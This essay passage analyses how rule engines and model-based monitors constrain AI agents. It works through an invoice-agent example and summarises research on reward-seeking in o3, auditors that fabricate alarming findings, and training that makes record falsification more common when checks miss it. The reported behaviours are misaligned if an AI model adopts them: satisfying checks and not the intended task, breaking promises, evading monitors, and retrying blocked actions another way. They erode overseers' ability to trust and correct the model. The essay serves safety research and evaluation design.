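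1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

of the time. It is surprising that the measured figure is lower, since adapting should help the attacker.

Rounding could explain the difference. If the single-attempt success rate were really 0.06%, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 5.8% of the time. The weak spots could also be concentrated in a few test cases. If attacks never succeeded in 93% of cases and succeeded on 1.4% of attempts in the other 7%, the average single-attempt rate would still be about 0.1%. But 100 attempts would succeed at least once in only 5.3% of cases, because most attempts would be made on cases where attacks never succeed. An attacker who knew which cases were weak would do much better than the average suggests.

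For the invoice agent, 100 attempts might mean 100 letters from a fraudulent supplier. An enforced rule always gives the same answer to the same request, so resending a blocked request 100 times achieves nothing. But a harmful request that gets through once will get through every time until someone changes the rule.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which code has a second model check every action, combines features of both kinds of rule. The check catches about 83% of overeager actions. If a blocked agent kept trying other ways to do the same thing, and the check's errors were independent, at least one of five attempts would get through 61% of the time. The check also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If one command in a thousand were overeager, it would block about five harmless commands for every overeager one it blocked.

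Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one. The 83% figure comes from overeager actions by the models Anthropic tested, and a later model's actions may be harder to judge. The judging model can improve too, so this guardrail need not stay fixed. Whether it keeps up probably depends on how often the two models miss the same problems.

### When a check becomes part of training

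The check starts to affect the model itself if developers train the model inside the scaffold. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an attempt earns a reward only when it passes the scaffold's check, training favours whatever passes, whether that is what the rule's author wanted or something harmful that the check misses.

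Suppose developers train the invoice agent on invoices with missing purchase orders. The agent falsifies the record in 1% of attempts and looks for the order honestly in the rest. The check misses 17% of the falsifications. For simplicity, assume that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by how often that kind earns a reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

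| | Order is easy to find | Order is hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that earn a reward | 60% | 5% |
| Falsified attempts that earn a reward | 17% | 17% |
| Share falsified before training | 1% | 1% |
| Share falsified after five rounds | Under 0.01% | 82% |

The same check makes the model more honest on the easy task and much less honest on the hard one. The effect depends on whether falsifying the record earns a reward more often than honest work does, so a check that catches 83% of falsified attempts can still encourage them if honest attempts usually fail. This is most likely to happen on tasks that models can't yet do, and developers have a commercial reason to train on those tasks.

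Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version of this calculation. A trait is any property that one can score in a model's output, such as whether it falsified a record. If s is that score, T is its average, and ω is an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The trait becomes more common if the outputs that have it gain probability on average. In the hard task above, the first round raises the share of falsified records from 1% to 3.3%, and the covariance equals that increase of 2.3 percentage points. The formula is the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait in evolutionary biology. It has a second term if the score of a given output can change, as it can when researchers measure the trait inside the model.

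Training can instill a trait that the reward doesn't directly target. Soubki and colleagues trained a language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer included in the prompt. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right. When suggestions were right at least half the time, following them was a good way to earn rewards, and models trained this way followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The model had only half a billion parameters, and copying may have been much easier for it than arithmetic.

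*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar problem in models trained to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. With a fixed score for each investigation, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they hadn't established. Scoring pairs of investigations against each other worked better, but the training also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep the auditors from raising false alarms. The trained auditor then matched a larger model on the paper's overall evaluation. So developers can improve a check that a model has learned to exploit, but only if they notice the exploitation.

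Products usually run models with frozen weights, which limits this problem after release but doesn't remove it, because selection can happen without changing weights. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the examples of a customer who assigns the next job to whichever agent completed the last one, and a platform that cuts off agents that break a rule. If a company tries several prompts for its invoice agent and keeps the one that triggers the fewest rejections, it may be choosing the most honest agent or the one whose misbehaviour its rules don't detect.

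### Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

A model could learn a separate trick for each check in training, or it could learn more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the more general tendency reward-seeking, and counts a monitor in a deployed product as a grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

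To solve this, the researchers changed what the model believes about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then wrote code in different styles, the difference showed whose preference they followed. The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. It mostly gave the right answer, but did less well on the model trained to please users.

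Højmark and colleagues applied it to four successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during training for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the law. The results changed little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later versions weren't just better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

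In another test, of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as preferring the other. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
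|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A company that tested it under a visible honesty check could conclude that training had improved it, but would learn little about how it behaves where the check doesn't apply. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

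Training a model to cheat on its tests seems to strengthen reward-seeking. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 in a version that outside researchers had trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original model and 15 in a version trained to cheat, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

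The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, so these results don't show that the released o3 behaves this way. They may not generalise to other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a training-course project, but it is enough to doubt that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

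### Why reward-seeking might spread

Differences in training could explain why reward-seeking grew in one model and not in another. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for separating the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

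The amount of practice each strategy gets helps explain the prediction. If a model makes 1,000 training attempts in one environment, it can practice a trick that works only there up to 1,000 times. If those attempts are spread over 100 environments, it can practice each local trick only about 10 times. But working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so the model can still practice that skill 1,000 times.

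An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, presents a toy model of the competition between reward-seeking and local approaches. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it initially earns more reward than the local approach or improves faster. Adding environments helps whichever approach transfers better between them. If reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as local skills, it dominates given enough variety in environments, even if it was very rare at the start.

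Both conditions are assumptions, and the essay warns against taking the details too seriously. The toy model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and assumes that getting better at the task itself does not help a reward-seeking model. One reader objected that it ignores the effort of reasoning about the grader, which a model might skip if it already knows how to do the task. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic generalises well too, so varied training should also favour useful general skills.

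Training models in many different scaffolds is a natural remedy for the gap between their behaviour in chat tests and their behaviour as agents. If the prediction is right, this remedy is less straightforward, because a model trained with many rule engines might learn either to respect limits on its authority or to identify what each engine checks. In either case, it would behave the same way under a familiar kind of check.

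### What would tell the predictions apart

A company could test this by running increasingly capable models with the same rules, tools and test invoices. Counting broken rules would reveal very little, because under both predictions the code keeps blocking the actions it covers. A rise in that count would mean that enforcement had failed. Instead, people would need to compare the payments that went through, including those that broke no rule, with what the company wanted, and count the mismatches. If mismatches stay flat or fall as models improve, the fixed rules still work. If they rise, and the increase comes from actions that nobody had listed, the sceptics are right.

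The test should measure ability and disposition separately, since a flat total could mean either that the models found no more gaps or that they found many and left them alone. In the first part, the company could ask each model to list ways payments could go wrong under the current rules, and count how many the rules miss. In the second, it could give each model ordinary work and count how often the model uses such a gap. A model that finds many gaps and rarely uses them is safe only as long as its disposition lasts, so the company would have to repeat the second part after every change to the model's training.

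It could also close each gap a model uses and then rerun the same invoices. If harm stayed low after a few corrections, that would suggest the gaps fall into a few families. If harm kept returning through slightly different actions, that would match the pattern Yudkowsky described, especially if it returned faster with more capable models.

To find out whether a model has just learned to satisfy a check, the company needs a second check for the same kind of harm, one that training didn't use and the model doesn't know about. For example, the rule engine might look for a matching purchase order in the agent's records, while an auditor confirms a sample of orders with the purchasing team. If later models pass the first check more often but the second no more often, training has probably taught them to satisfy the first check rather than to pay valid invoices. The sample has to be large, because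 even 3,000 payments without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand.
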